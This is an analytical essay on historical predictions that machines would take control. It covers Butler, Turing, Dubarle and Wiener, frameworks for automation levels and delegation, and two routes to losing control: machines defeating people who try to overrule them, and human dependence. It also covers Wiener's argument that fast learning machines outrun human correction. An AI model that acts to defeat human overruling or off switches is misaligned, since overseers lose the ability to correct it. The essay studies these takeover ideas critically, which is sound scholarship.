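# Early predictions that machines would take control, tested against records of delegation to automated systems

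## What it means for machines to take control

In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing wrote that "at some stage" people should expect the machines "to take control". Other writers also argued that machines might come to make the decisions that people make. Samuel Butler, later a novelist, made a version of the argument in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, and the mathematicians Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good made theirs once electronic computers existed. People have since handed many tasks and decisions over to machines. Autopilots fly airliners for hours at a time, programs buy and sell shares, and AI agents (language models that plan a task, use software tools and act on the results) write code and make purchases. Whether any of this fulfils Turing's prediction depends on what counts as taking control, which he did not define.

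It is hard to say what evidence would show that the prediction of machines taking control was true or false. A machine beating people at some test of reasoning would hardly be enough to confirm it. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for about twenty years, but people still run the chess federations. A company letting software place its orders would not be enough either, if the company could switch the software off and carry on. Two people who both expected machines to do more of the work could look at the same company, with its software trading all day, and disagree about whether the prediction was coming true or the business was using a tool.

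Turing may not have meant his prediction as a warning. Bernardo Gonçalves, a Cambridge scholar who has written on Turing's two BBC radio talks from that same year, reads him as hopeful. In his reading, Turing wanted a different society, in which machines that learned from their own experience would help to distribute power. A test of the prediction should therefore not depend on whether the outcome is welcome.

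### Five things that can change separately

A system's *capability* is what it can do when someone tests it, and *delegation* is the act of handing it a task, a resource or a decision. For example, a firm that trades shares can test a trading system's capability by simulating trades at last year's prices and adding up the profit. Delegation starts when the firm stops testing and gives the system a portfolio to manage.

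Recent writing on AI agents includes authority in the definition of delegation. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegation goes wrong, defines the term as the transfer of authority to execute a task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, holds that delegation involves assigning responsibility and authority along with the work. These definitions suit someone designing a system but are awkward for someone counting cases, because a firm may ask a system every morning for a list of shares worth buying and let it buy none of them. The firm has then delegated a task without granting permission to spend.

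*Autonomy* is how much a system does without a human instructing it or approving its actions along the way. A trading system has little autonomy if a trader has to approve every order, and a lot if the trader sets a goal on Monday and reads the results on Friday. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey that found no standard definition of "agent", describes autonomy as the capacity to operate without external guidance. "Capacity" is the wrong word for a record of actual use, because a system that could run unattended for a week runs unattended for only an hour at a time if its owners step in every hour.

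*Authority* is permission to make a decision take effect. The trading system has it when its orders commit the firm's money. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for giving agents verifiable digital identities, gives the example of Alice, who lets her agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times, after which the permission expires.

A system's autonomy and its authority can vary separately. If a firm leaves its system alone for a month with an account of pretend money, the system has a great deal of autonomy but no authority. If a clerk instead starts the system once a day to set the price for one block of shares worth $10 million, and the firm treats that price as binding, the system has serious authority but almost no autonomy. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) deliberately combines the two, grading each system by the strongest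 action it takes without a new human decision.

*Control* is the practical ability to set a system's aims, overrule it and take back what one has delegated to it. A trading firm has control if a manager can change its system's objective, cancel an order before it goes out, and shut the system down and trade without it. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on people's right to let software use their online accounts, includes the power to revoke in its definition of delegation and argues that without this power, delegation begins to resemble a transfer of the account. But a right to revoke does not guarantee the ability to do so. The firm may be entitled to shut the system down but unable to trade without it because it no longer employs anyone who can price a share.

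Stopping an automated system also doesn't undo what it has already done. Tomašev and colleagues list financial trades and database deletions among irreversible tasks, and a manager who shuts down a trading system at noon still owns whatever it bought at 11:59. They also borrow the idea of a span of control from management theory, where it means the number of workers one manager can effectively manage, and ask how many agents one expert could watch without tiring and missing things. If a trader must approve four thousand orders an hour, the approvals are a formality and the firm has less control than its rules suggest.

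"Control" also has a weaker sense. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes agents as systems in which language models keep "control over how they accomplish tasks", a definition that Lassiter and Bent quote. Control in this sense is freedom to choose a method. It belongs under autonomy, and however much of it a system has, it would not show that Turing was right about machines taking control.

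At the oil company ExxonMobil, an AI system that reaches one of the five stages does not necessarily move on to the next. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) grades the company's AI systems on two five-level scales, one for what a system can do and one for what it may do. One system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and finish the job from a stated goal, which is the fourth level of capability, but the company holds it to the third level of permission, where a person approves the important steps, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data downstream. A second system helps engineers who review some 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks by itself, but the company lets it only advise, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well. The company's own staff picked these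 two cases to illustrate a framework, so the cases show that capability and permission can differ, but not how often they do.

Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems built on language models to help keep online services running. Fourteen only give advice, six look up evidence on their own initiative but are not allowed to change anything, and two are allowed to change a live service within narrow limits. The audit grades the behaviour that each system showed in its published evaluation, so companies may well allow more privately.

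A machine can also have more authority than ability. Zhao and colleagues point out that a simple controller can carry out one pre-approved repair with no general ability to diagnose a fault. Likewise, a trading firm that connects a crude rule, "sell if the price falls five per cent", to its entire account has given broad authority to a program that can do very little. If the firm cannot disconnect the rule, it has lost control of a machine far less able than its own traders.

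### The scale of automation levels

Engineers had terms for part of this long before AI agents existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) introduced a ten-step scale that runs from work done by people alone to work done by a machine alone. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gave the scale a widely cited form, which *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) reprints. Each step on such a scale is called an automation level.

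| Level | What the computer does | The trading system at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | A trader picks and places every order alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | It lists every order the firm could place |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It lists five |
| 4 | Suggests one | It recommends a single order |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | It sends the order after a trader clicks "yes" |
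| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It waits thirty seconds and sends the order |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs people | It trades and reports each trade |
| 8 | Acts, and informs people only if they ask | It trades and keeps a log that people can request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs people only if it decides to | It trades and selects what to report |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring people | It trades and takes no instructions |

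The steps differ in kind. Levels two to four differ in how much choice the person has left. Levels five and six differ in what happens when the person doesn't respond. If a trader is out at lunch, the order doesn't go through at level five but does at level six. At levels seven to nine the computer always acts, and the levels differ only in what people are told about it.

Parasuraman and colleagues also separated four kinds of work that a machine might take over: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. The ten-step scale describes the third kind, but each of the four can be automated to a different level. The trading firm might let computers collect and forecast prices without human involvement, keep the choice of trade at level five, and have software split each approved order into small pieces and send them off. No single level would then describe how automated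 its trading is. The six read-only systems in the audit by Zhao and colleagues are a real example of this unevenness, because they are high on the scale for gathering and analysing information but at the bottom for acting. So a claim that algorithms "take part in" most of the trades on some market could mean that machines fetch the prices or that they decide which trades to make.

The number of steps from manual to automatic control is a matter of convenience. Gawron notes that some aircraft operators recognise three: flying by hand, using the autopilot for short periods, and leaving it connected to the flight computer for hours. ExxonMobil chose five, and its staff acknowledge that other organisations may want more or fewer.

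The ten-level scale describes how people and a machine divide the work at a given moment, but it does not record who may change that division. Control depends on whether people could change it. An airbag works at level ten, since it fires without consulting anyone and the driver has no time to object. Airbags have not taken control of motoring, because people design them, can recall them, and could stop using them tomorrow with a known increase in deaths. The trading firm might likewise run at level ten all day and go back to level five the next morning. If it instead stayed at level five for years, approving every order, it would look safer on the scale, even if the last employee who could judge an order on its merits had retired in the meantime.

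### Two routes to losing control

Writers who predicted a loss of control gave two different accounts of how it would happen. In the first, *control by superior ability*, machines prevail because they outdo people at whatever settles a contest between them, such as planning or invention. It matters little what authority anyone meant to give them. When the managers of the trading firm try to shut the system down, they fail because the system is skilled enough to stop them.

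The second is *control by dependence*, in which people hand over one decision after another, each time for a sensible reason, until they can no longer take the decisions back. This requires no contest between people and machines, and the machine need not have any aims of its own. For example, a trading firm may have a working off switch for its automated system but be unable to use it without closing the business, because its rivals trade at machine speed and its own traders left years ago.

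Aviation psychology offers some evidence for one part of the second story, the loss of skill. In work by Endsley and Kiris from 1995, which Gawron summarises, people had to cope after an automated system failed. Those who had been working by hand gave the most correct answers, and those who had been working under full automation gave the fewest. A later study of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator had a more mixed result. Their hand-flying and instrument scanning held up, but the thinking parts of the job suffered. They navigated less well without the flight computer and were worse at recognising failures without automated help. These are small studies of individuals, and every one of those pilots could still turn the autopilot off. They support the idea that automation can erode skill, but they don't show that this leads to machines taking control.

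The two routes should leave different evidence. Superior ability would show in failed attempts to overrule a system that outmanoeuvred the people making them, while dependence would show in how often organisations take back delegated tasks and what they lose when they do. A rise in delegation alone is consistent with either route, and with nobody losing control at all. Control can also be observed only when someone tries to use it, so a firm that never switches off its trading system does not know whether it could.

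### The parts of a forecast

A forecast may have four parts: an event, a condition, a date and a probability. Turing's sentence describes a vague event. The condition, that people succeed in building machines that think, comes from the rest of his essay. The date is only "at some stage". He gives no numerical probability, but the word "expect" suggests better than even odds.

If a forecast describes an event vaguely, people who disagree about whether it came true can cite the same evidence. For example, they could disagree about whether a firm whose software trades all day has handed over control. If a forecast depends on a condition that is never met, it is neither right nor wrong, and it is unfair to score it as a miss. A forecast with no date can never be proved wrong, because the event could still happen later. If someone gives an event a 10 per cent chance, they aren't refuted when it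 doesn't happen, and a single occurrence is only weak evidence against them. Testing their accuracy requires many such forecasts, to see whether about one in ten of the events happens.

A complete prediction about the trading firm is that, if it lets the system trade without approval for two years, there is a 20 per cent probability that it will have tried and failed to return to human traders by the end of 2030. Somebody could check that, but people would still argue about what counts as failing. For example, if the firm went back to human traders, lost money for a month and switched the system on again, they could disagree about whether it was unable to do without the system or merely preferred the profit.

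A mechanism is separate from the four parts. People can use it to work out what they should see before the event if the forecaster is right about how it will happen, such as machines defeating attempts to overrule them, or organisations finding it more and more expensive to take a task back. For a forecast with no date, such as Turing's, these intermediate signs are most of what can be tested.

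## What Butler and Turing predicted

Samuel Butler was 27 and living in New Zealand when he first argued that machines would come to rule people. He had read Charles Darwin's *Origin of Species* soon after arriving there in 1859, and he applied its ideas to machinery in a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*. The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, printed it on 13 June 1863 under the pen name Cellarius. He later expanded the letter into three chapters of *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a country whose people have destroyed most of their machines. Turing cited *Erewhon* in the same sentence where he said he expected machines to take control, so his prediction depends partly on Butler's.

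### Butler's argument

Butler began with how fast machines had developed. They had gone from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, a steamship far larger than any other of its day, while animals and plants had barely changed. In *Erewhon* he gave the argument to a local scholar, whose treatise, *The Book of the Machines*, the narrator translates. The scholar supposes that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years, points to how far machines have come in the last thousand, and asks what they will become if the world lasts another twenty million. He fears the speed of this change rather than any existing machine, because he sees no sign that human minds or bodies will improve at a similar rate.

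In the 1863 letter, Butler also suggested that machines improve because "subservience to the use of man" does for them what natural selection does for animals. Buyers and builders keep and copy the machines that serve people well and let the others fall out of use. Machines can therefore become more capable over generations without any ambition of their own.

*Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018), a history of the idea of evolving machines, describes how Butler answered the objection that machines do not have descendants. In *Erewhon*, he argued that a group of machines can reproduce even if no single machine can, just as some plants need bees to pollinate them and only some of the ants in a colony breed. Other machines already made most machines, he argued, and people helped them reproduce as bees help plants.

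Butler's Erewhonian scholar complains that people spend huge amounts of labour and thought on making machines "breed better and better" because they believe this is in their own interest. Each improvement gives them a reason to rely on the machine and to pay for the next improvement. Butler thought people already relied very heavily on machines. The scholar imagines that every machine vanishes at once, down to the knives and the clothes, along with the knowledge of how to make more, and reckons that the human race would be extinct in six weeks.

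Butler predicted that people's dependence on machines would lead to the machines' supremacy. In 1863 he wrote that more men were becoming "slaves" to machines every day and that the outcome was "simply a question of time". He called for "war to the death" against every machine. He expected some readers to object that nobody could do without machines any more, and answered that, if so, "the mischief is already done" and people's servitude had begun.

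Butler's argument is clever, but it applies equally to farming. People in 1863 could not have given up either machines or farming without mass starvation, and it would be odd to conclude that wheat was in control. Being unable to give something up is only one part of losing control. A Victorian mill owner could not run the business without steam engines, but could stop any one of them, sell it, or connect it to looms instead of spindles. Butler had a good case that people could no longer give up machinery as a whole, but he did not show that machines were setting anyone's aims.

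Butler's view of life under the machines became less cheerful between the two versions. In 1863 he expected them to look after people as people look after horses and dogs. They would have good reason to be kind, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. By 1872, Taylor and Dorin point out, he described machines as parasites on people's preference for material comfort. He also worried that machinery would make the strong and the weak equally capable, so that natural selection would stop keeping human bodies fit. The Erewhonian scholar adds that it will never be safe to put much trust in a machine's moral sense.

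Butler claimed to be certain but gave no date. He did make one intermediate prediction that can be checked. In his day, one locomotive could warn another only by whistling to the other's driver, and Butler's scholar expected that machines would some day hear each other without human ears in between. Airliners now carry collision-avoidance computers that exchange signals to coordinate which aircraft should climb and which should descend. The scholar was right about the communication, but it has not put the computers in command of the aircraft, and pilots ordinarily fly the manoeuvre themselves.

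### Machines as limbs

On 29 July 1865 The Press printed a second letter by Butler, *Lucubratio Ebria* (roughly, "drunken night thoughts"), which contradicted the first. Butler now wrote that it was a mistake to treat machines as living things and expect them to triumph over mankind, and he blamed "a previous correspondent of this paper", meaning himself. He described machines as extra limbs that people had added to their own bodies. A stick lengthened the arm, a pocket-book held part of its owner's memory, and a railway train was a "seven-leagued foot" that five hundred people could own at once.

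Butler seems to have been trying out two ways of looking at the same facts rather than changing his mind between the two letters. Four weeks before the second letter appeared in New Zealand, a London paper, *The Reasoner*, printed an enlarged version of the first. In his 1901 preface to *Erewhon*, Butler recalled that he drew on both letters for the novel.

Both letters start from the same facts, that people make more machines every year and can do less without them. The first letter treats this as evidence that people are becoming servants, and the second as evidence that they are growing, with machines as new limbs. A reader of The Press could not have chosen between the two by counting the watches and railway engines in Christchurch. The reader would have needed to know what happened when someone wanted one thing and the machinery was set up to do another. The second letter was closer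 to the truth if the person could change the machinery, and the first if the person had to give way every time.

The 1865 letter also discusses the power of the people who own machines. Butler wrote that a rich man who could take a steamship to England was a more highly organised creature than a poor man who could not, and that the Rothschilds, the banking family, were the most astonishing organisms the world had ever seen. He admitted that this was open to question. Still, his argument describes an outcome that the first letter leaves out, in which most people lose power to a few others rather than to machines.

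Two later works of fiction each depict one of the two routes to a loss of control. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground and rely on a worldwide Machine for all their physical needs. They die because its repair system breaks down, not because it revolts. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which brought the word "robot" into English, factory-made workers come to despise their makers and rise against them. The besieged humans can bargain only with the secret formula for making more robots.

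### Turing's statements from 1947 to 1951

On 20 February 1947 Turing lectured to the London Mathematical Society about the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), a computer he was designing at the National Physical Laboratory. He divided the people who would work with it into masters, who would write its programs, and servants, who would feed it cards and repair it. He said that machinery could replace the servants, but that the masters were also "liable to get replaced", because once a technique became routine somebody could write a program that let the computer carry it out alone. He expected the masters to defend their jobs by surrounding their work with mystery and "well-chosen gibberish". Tech Monitor's *Tech Time Machine* reprinted his words on the lecture's seventieth anniversary.

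Turing predicted that people would delegate work to machines as it became routine. This does not by itself imply a loss of human control, since a laboratory that replaces its programmers with a program still has a director. But if parts of the director's job also become routine, the same reasoning applies to them, and Turing named no point at which it would stop.

The lecture, printed in Jack Copeland's edition of Turing's papers, *The Essential Turing* (2004), ends with a discussion of learning. Turing wanted a machine that could learn from experience, and thought it could do so if it were allowed to alter its own instructions. He asked for "fair play" when people tested its intelligence. Mathematicians blunder when they try new methods, he argued, and a machine that must never be wrong cannot be intelligent. Mathematicians also have years of training behind them, so he thought the machine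 should have contact with human beings to adapt to their standards. Four years later he described people struggling to keep up with the standard set by the machines.

Turing's 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory, "Intelligent Machinery", began its list of objections with people's unwillingness to admit that mankind could have rivals in intellectual power. He called this objection emotional and thought that argument would do little to overcome it, though building the machines would probably have some effect.

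Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question of whether machines can think with one based on a party game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. He also discussed people's fear of rivals, in the "heads in the sand" objection that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope they can't. Turing said that people like to believe man is superior because then there is no danger of him losing his "commanding position". The paper does not predict that he will lose it, but it ends with the hope that machines will eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields.

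In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk from about 1951, Turing predicted that machines would take control. He gave it on The '51 Society, a BBC radio programme made in Manchester in which a panel discussed each guest's talk. The regular panellists included the mathematician Max Newman, who had taught Turing at Cambridge, and the philosopher Michael Polanyi.

His other radio talk of the time, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, aired on 15 May 1951 and again on 3 July. Most of it defends the view that it is reasonable to describe digital computers as brains. Near the end, Turing suggests that a machine might think more intelligently than people do and asks where that would leave humanity, but he does not say that the machines would be in control.

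### From ability to control

The argument in the talk to The '51 Society takes up only a few sentences. Written out as steps, it goes like this:

1. People can build machines that think and that learn from experience.
2. Once they have done so, it will probably not be long before the machines outstrip "our feeble powers".
3. The machines will not die.
4. They will be able to converse with each other "to sharpen their wits".
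5. Therefore, at some stage, people should expect the machines to take control.

Turing assumes "for the sake of argument" that thinking machines are possible. He then argues that they would probably soon outstrip us, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. These reasons are weaker than they look. Mathematicians die, but their theorems survive, and they have always sharpened their wits on each other. Machines would gain an advantage only if they lost less from one generation to the next than people do, or talked to each other faster or more productively. That is plausible, but Turing does not argue for it.

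Steps one to four are only about ability. Step five introduces control, which Turing connects to the earlier steps only with the word "therefore". He does not say what the machines would control, what they would want, or why the people who built them and supplied their electricity would be unable to stop them. He adds only that the machines would take control in the way Butler mentions in *Erewhon*.

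Butler's argument doesn't fill this gap. His machines gain power because people find it profitable to feed, mend and breed them, which could happen even if the machines remained quite stupid. Turing's premises suit machines that take control because they are cleverer than people, but he cited a book in which Butler argues mainly that machines would gain control because people depend on them.

The argument can be repaired in two ways, and Turing did not choose between them. People might hand decisions to the machines because the machines decided better, much as Turing had said in 1947 that people would hand over any technique that had become routine. Or the machines might use their abilities to get their way against people trying to stop them, but that also assumes the machines' aims would conflict with their owners'.

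A sceptic could object that cleverness does not reliably bring control even among people. Prime ministers are seldom their countries' best mathematicians, and company directors give orders to engineers who are cleverer than they are. The reply is that these people all have roughly similar ability, so a better comparison is between people and other animals. Farmers control pigs, and intelligence is very likely part of the reason. Turing seems to have had this comparison in mind, because in the May talk he said that people faced a similar danger of being "superseded by the pig or the rat". The disagreement is therefore partly about how large the gap in ability between machines and people would become. In his argument, Turing described that gap only with the phrase "feeble powers".

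The exact phrase is also weak evidence, because the published versions of the passage differ in wording and the Turing archive at King's College, Cambridge, holds several typescripts of the talk.

In the May talk, Turing separates ability from control. He supposes that people might stay in charge of the machines, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments", and says that the human race would still feel very humbled. The machines he describes here are more intelligent than people but don't control them. His words "even if we could" leave open whether the off switch would work, but he would have had no reason to suggest that people might stay in charge if he believed that control followed automatically from intelligence.

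A few sentences later, Turing calls the new danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and says that "if it comes at all" it will almost certainly be "within the next millennium". He means the danger that machines will supersede people in intelligence, and he says nothing here about a takeover. He was nearly sure that this would happen by about 2951 if it ever happened, but he gave no probability that it ever would. Even if it hadn't happened by the year 3000, that would not refute him, and the 75 years since 1951 are a small part of the period he allowed.

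In the May talk, Turing also accepted that a machine does only what people order it to do, unless it is faulty, but he denied that the people giving the orders need to know what the consequences will be. This bears on control, though he made the point for another purpose. Ada Lovelace had written in the nineteenth century that a computing machine can do only what people know how to order it to perform. Douglas Hartree, who opened the BBC series in which Turing was speaking, repeated this with approval and told listeners that the machine follows its instructions "literally and blindly". Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, compared the talks and found that Newman doubted Lovelace's claim and Turing opposed it.

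If Turing was right, a person could keep the authority to give a machine every one of its orders and still fail to set its aims, because the orders would have results that nobody intended. This would have explained how machines' ability could lead to a loss of human control much better than his "therefore" did, but he used it only to argue that a machine could be original.

### The forecast for the year 2000

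Turing made one prediction with a date and a number. He wrote in 1950 that in about fifty years it would be possible to program computers, with a storage capacity of about 10⁹, to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would identify the players correctly no more than 70 per cent of the time after five minutes of questions. A machine could meet this standard by fooling three interrogators in ten, even though an interrogator who tossed a coin would be wrong half the time.

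He gave other versions on the radio. In the May 1951 talk he thought it probable that by the end of the century it would be "extremely difficult to guess" whether a man or a machine was answering, which sounds more demanding than his 1950 figure of 70 per cent. In a BBC discussion in January 1952 he said success was "at least 100 years" away. These predictions need not contradict each other, because in 1952 he was answering Newman, who had asked about a machine that would stand a chance with no questions barred, whereas in 1950 he had allowed five minutes and a fair number of correct guesses.

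No machine had met Turing's 1950 standard by the year 2000. In 2017, Tech Monitor judged that computers were no closer to truly passing the test, even though they had far more storage and processing power than Turing had expected.

That verdict is now out of date. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reports two controlled experiments, one with undergraduates and one with people recruited online. Each interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular sort of young person, interrogators chose it as the human 73 per cent of the time. They were therefore right in 27 per cent of those games, below both Turing's 70 per cent and the 50 per cent expected from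 guessing. Against Meta's Llama 3.1, which had the same instructions, they were right 44 per cent of the time.

GPT-4.5 did much worse without instructions to play a part, passing as the human in 36 per cent of games. That still meets the 1950 standard but would hardly satisfy the 1951 one. The experiment also included ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's statements into questions. Interrogators identified it correctly 77 per cent of the time, only seven points above Turing's 1950 limit of 70 per cent, so that limit was not very demanding, at least for interrogators with no special training.

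Turing was right that a machine could do this, but his date was about 25 years too early. His figure for storage has so far proved less accurate. He allowed 10⁹ binary digits, or about 125 megabytes. The version of Llama 3.1 in the experiment has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which take up about 6.5 trillion binary digits at the usual sixteen each, more than six thousand times his figure. A program of the size he had in mind may still win the game, but the programs that won were larger.

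The imitation game measures a narrow capability, so passing it doesn't settle whether machines would take control. The interrogator doesn't entrust the machine with any task, money or decision, and can walk away after five minutes. A success in 2025 supports Turing's judgement about what machines would be able to do. This makes the first two steps of his 1951 argument more believable, but not the fifth.

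### The dispute over Turing's irony

If Turing was joking about machines taking control, there may be no forecast to test. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot comes close to this view in *Mocking AI Panic* (2015). She reads his remarks as "gentle mockery" of people who feared intelligent machines, but allows that the humour had "a serious edge". Copeland was blunter in his 2004 edition, calling the passages "comic-strip stuff".

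*Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 Oxford University Press blog article, collects newspaper stories from the late 1940s in which electronic brains would turn people into "degenerate serfs". When the National Physical Laboratory showed the public a trial version of the ACE, the press found it nearly as frightening as the atom bomb. The article interprets Turing as making fun of such stories, and his mention of *Erewhon*, a satire, as a signal to his listeners that he was being ironic.

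Some reviewers of *Erewhon* took Butler's chapters on machines as an attempt to make Darwin look absurd. In the preface to the second edition, Butler protested that nothing was further from his intention. He called the chapters an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", aimed at a book he would not name. By his own account, then, he knowingly wrote a faulty argument, but not to ridicule Darwin. Turing's citation of the book does not by itself show whether he meant it seriously or as a joke.

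Jones reports that no sound recording of Turing's May talk survives, so historians have to judge its tone from a typed transcript and Turing's script. Jones found only one review, by Martin Armstrong in The Listener, the BBC's weekly magazine. Armstrong did not treat the talk as comedy. He disliked the idea of thinking machines because he thought it misused the word "think", but he said the idea did not frighten him.

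Gonçalves, whose hopeful reading of Turing comes from *Irony with a Point* (2023), argues that the remarks were satire aimed at intellectuals who used their positions to protect their power. Turing described them as masters with their gibberish in 1947, as people with "more to lose" in the 1948 report, and as people afraid for their jobs in the talk to The '51 Society. Some of them had attacked Turing in public. Geoffrey Jefferson, a professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, gave a lecture in June 1949 against the idea of mechanical minds and warned that it lent itself to dangerous political dogmas. Turing told The Times that a machine's sonnet would be "better appreciated by another machine", and the British Medical Journal thought he probably did not mean it too seriously. In Gonçalves's view, irony let Turing express shocking opinions to an audience that was not ready for them. Denis Williams,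 a friend from Cambridge, remembered that with Turing "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled".

The best evidence that Turing was serious is that he said similar things every year from 1947 to 1951, to mathematicians and in a technical report as well as on the radio. Repetition alone doesn't rule out a joke, but a technical report to his employer is an unlikely place for one. However, the claims he repeated were that machines might rival people in intellect and that clever people would resent it. Among these statements, only the talk to The '51 Society includes the expectation that machines would take control. Gonçalves therefore has a strong case that Turing was serious about machines' ability, but a weaker one that he was serious about machines taking control.

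If Proudfoot is right, the takeover sentence shouldn't be counted as either a correct or a failed prediction, and Turing's real forecasts were the plain ones about the imitation game. But her reading is hard to apply consistently. The Oxford University Press article treats the word "remote" in the May talk as Turing's sober opinion, but treats the remark about being "greatly humbled", from the same passage, as a joke. *Mocking AI Panic* also combines the two talks, placing the thousand-year deadline from one directly before the other's statement about machines taking control. This makes it look as if Turing forecast that machines would take control by 2951, which he never did.

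If Gonçalves is right, the takeover sentence expresses something Turing believed, but it is a forecast about particular people. The test is whether work that once needed an expert has become routine, and whether experts have lost their say over it as a result. The hope that this would help distribute power depended on individuals educating their own machines. Large companies train today's leading models, so an expert who loses authority to a machine may in practice lose it to the company that runs the machine.

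## Predictions with mechanisms and dates: Wiener, Samuel, Good and Simon

Before Turing gave his radio talks, Dominique Dubarle, a French Dominican theologian interested in logic, had described a machine that would bring power to the people who ran it. He imagined this *machine à gouverner*, or machine for governing, in a review of Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* published in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948. Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had proposed in the book a science of control and communication in animals and machines. Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021), a polemic against computerised administration, reprints Dubarle's review in full.

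### Dubarle's governing machine

Dubarle started from devices that existed or looked feasible in 1948. Anti-aircraft crews already had instruments that estimated where a pilot would fly next once he knew he was under fire. Machines that could run a postal cheque office or beat an average chess player seemed possible. He argued that governing resembles a game with many players and incomplete rules, so a machine might collect figures on production and markets, allow for the average person's psychology, and work out what would probably happen next and what the state should do about it.

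A state with such a machine would be the shrewdest player in every game and the only one coordinating them all. Everyone else would have to choose between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with the state's plan. The state would need no violence to force this choice, because it would win by playing better.

Dubarle did not expect this very soon, because people change their behaviour when they see the results of earlier moves, so the rules of the game keep changing. His example was the Gallup poll, which had just failed to predict Harry Truman's victory in the American presidential election. He thought forecasts of human affairs could become stable only if most people were unaware enough for the well-informed to exploit them, or were willing to leave decisions to a few leaders.

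Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, a study of how the French received the article, shows that it appeared less than ten weeks after *Cybernetics*, when France had no computers. Triclot also argues that the French later kept Dubarle's idea but dropped the horror, and so came to see the computer as a tool for the rational management of organisations.

Wiener replied to Dubarle in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) that the governing machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. He feared instead that one group of people would use such machines, "though helpless by themselves", to increase its control over everyone else. He also feared that politicians might manage populations by methods as narrow as a machine's, whether or not they had one.

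If Wiener was right, a count of automated decisions would not reveal the danger. Suppose a ministry lets a computer decide who receives a pension. The count rises by the same amount whether citizens can vote the minister out and change the rules, or the minister has used the computer to get rid of every official who might have objected. Citizens have lost some control in the second case, even though the computer hasn't taken control in either.

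### Wiener's argument in 1960

Ten years later Wiener was more worried about the machines themselves. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular saying that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. He complained that people took this to mean they could interfere with a machine at any moment and change its policy, and so dismissed Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind.

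His main evidence was an IBM program that played checkers (draughts). It scored each legal move by adding up factors such as pieces won and freedom to move, each with its own weight, and played the move with the highest score. From time to time it stopped playing, went over the record of past games to find which weights best matched the games that ended in a win, and then resumed with the new weights.

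Suppose such a program starts by counting ten points for a captured piece and two for each move still open to it. A capture that closes off three of its moves scores 10 − 6 = 4, so the program may well make it. After reviewing its defeats, the program might count five points for a piece and three for an open move. The same capture now scores 5 − 9 = −4, so the program declines it. The programmer never told it to refuse such captures and would discover the change by watching it play.

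According to Wiener, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, the program could beat the man who had written it. He said that learning machines of this kind therefore escaped from the "completely effective control" of their maker. He acknowledged that the program could weigh only the factors on its programmer's list, and that it was clumsy at finishing off a beaten opponent because it used the same strategy throughout the game.

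Wiener next argued that even if people could eventually understand everything a machine did, they might take longer to understand it than the machine took to do it. They would then criticize it too late to prevent the damage. He compared this to driving a car, which may hit a wall before the driver can react to seeing it. The machine need not be more intelligent than its owner for this to happen. If a trading system sends 100 orders a second and its manager takes thirty seconds to notice a mistake, the firm has placed 3,000 orders by then.

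Wiener then argued that an off switch is not enough, because people also need to know when to use it. He contrasted paralysis, in which a patient cannot move, with locomotor ataxia, in which a patient may have good muscles but falls over because they can no longer sense their body's position. People who own a fast machine may similarly be able to stop it but lack the information to know that they should. This is a good answer to Turing's suggestion of turning off the power at strategic moments, which depends on someone recognising those moments.

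The last step is that a machine pursuing a badly stated purpose will give its owners what they asked for rather than what they wanted. Wiener illustrated this with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation money from the factory whose machinery has just killed his son. He had made the same point in a 1949 essay that The New York Times commissioned and then turned down. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes him as writing there that machines will do what people ask "and not what we ought to ask them to do".

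Wiener concluded that if people use a machine that acts too fast and too irrevocably for them to interfere, they had better be "quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really desire. The danger requires both a wrong purpose and a failure to intervene in time. A firm can therefore avoid it by stating its purpose perfectly, or by using a machine slow enough that it can correct the instructions as it goes along.

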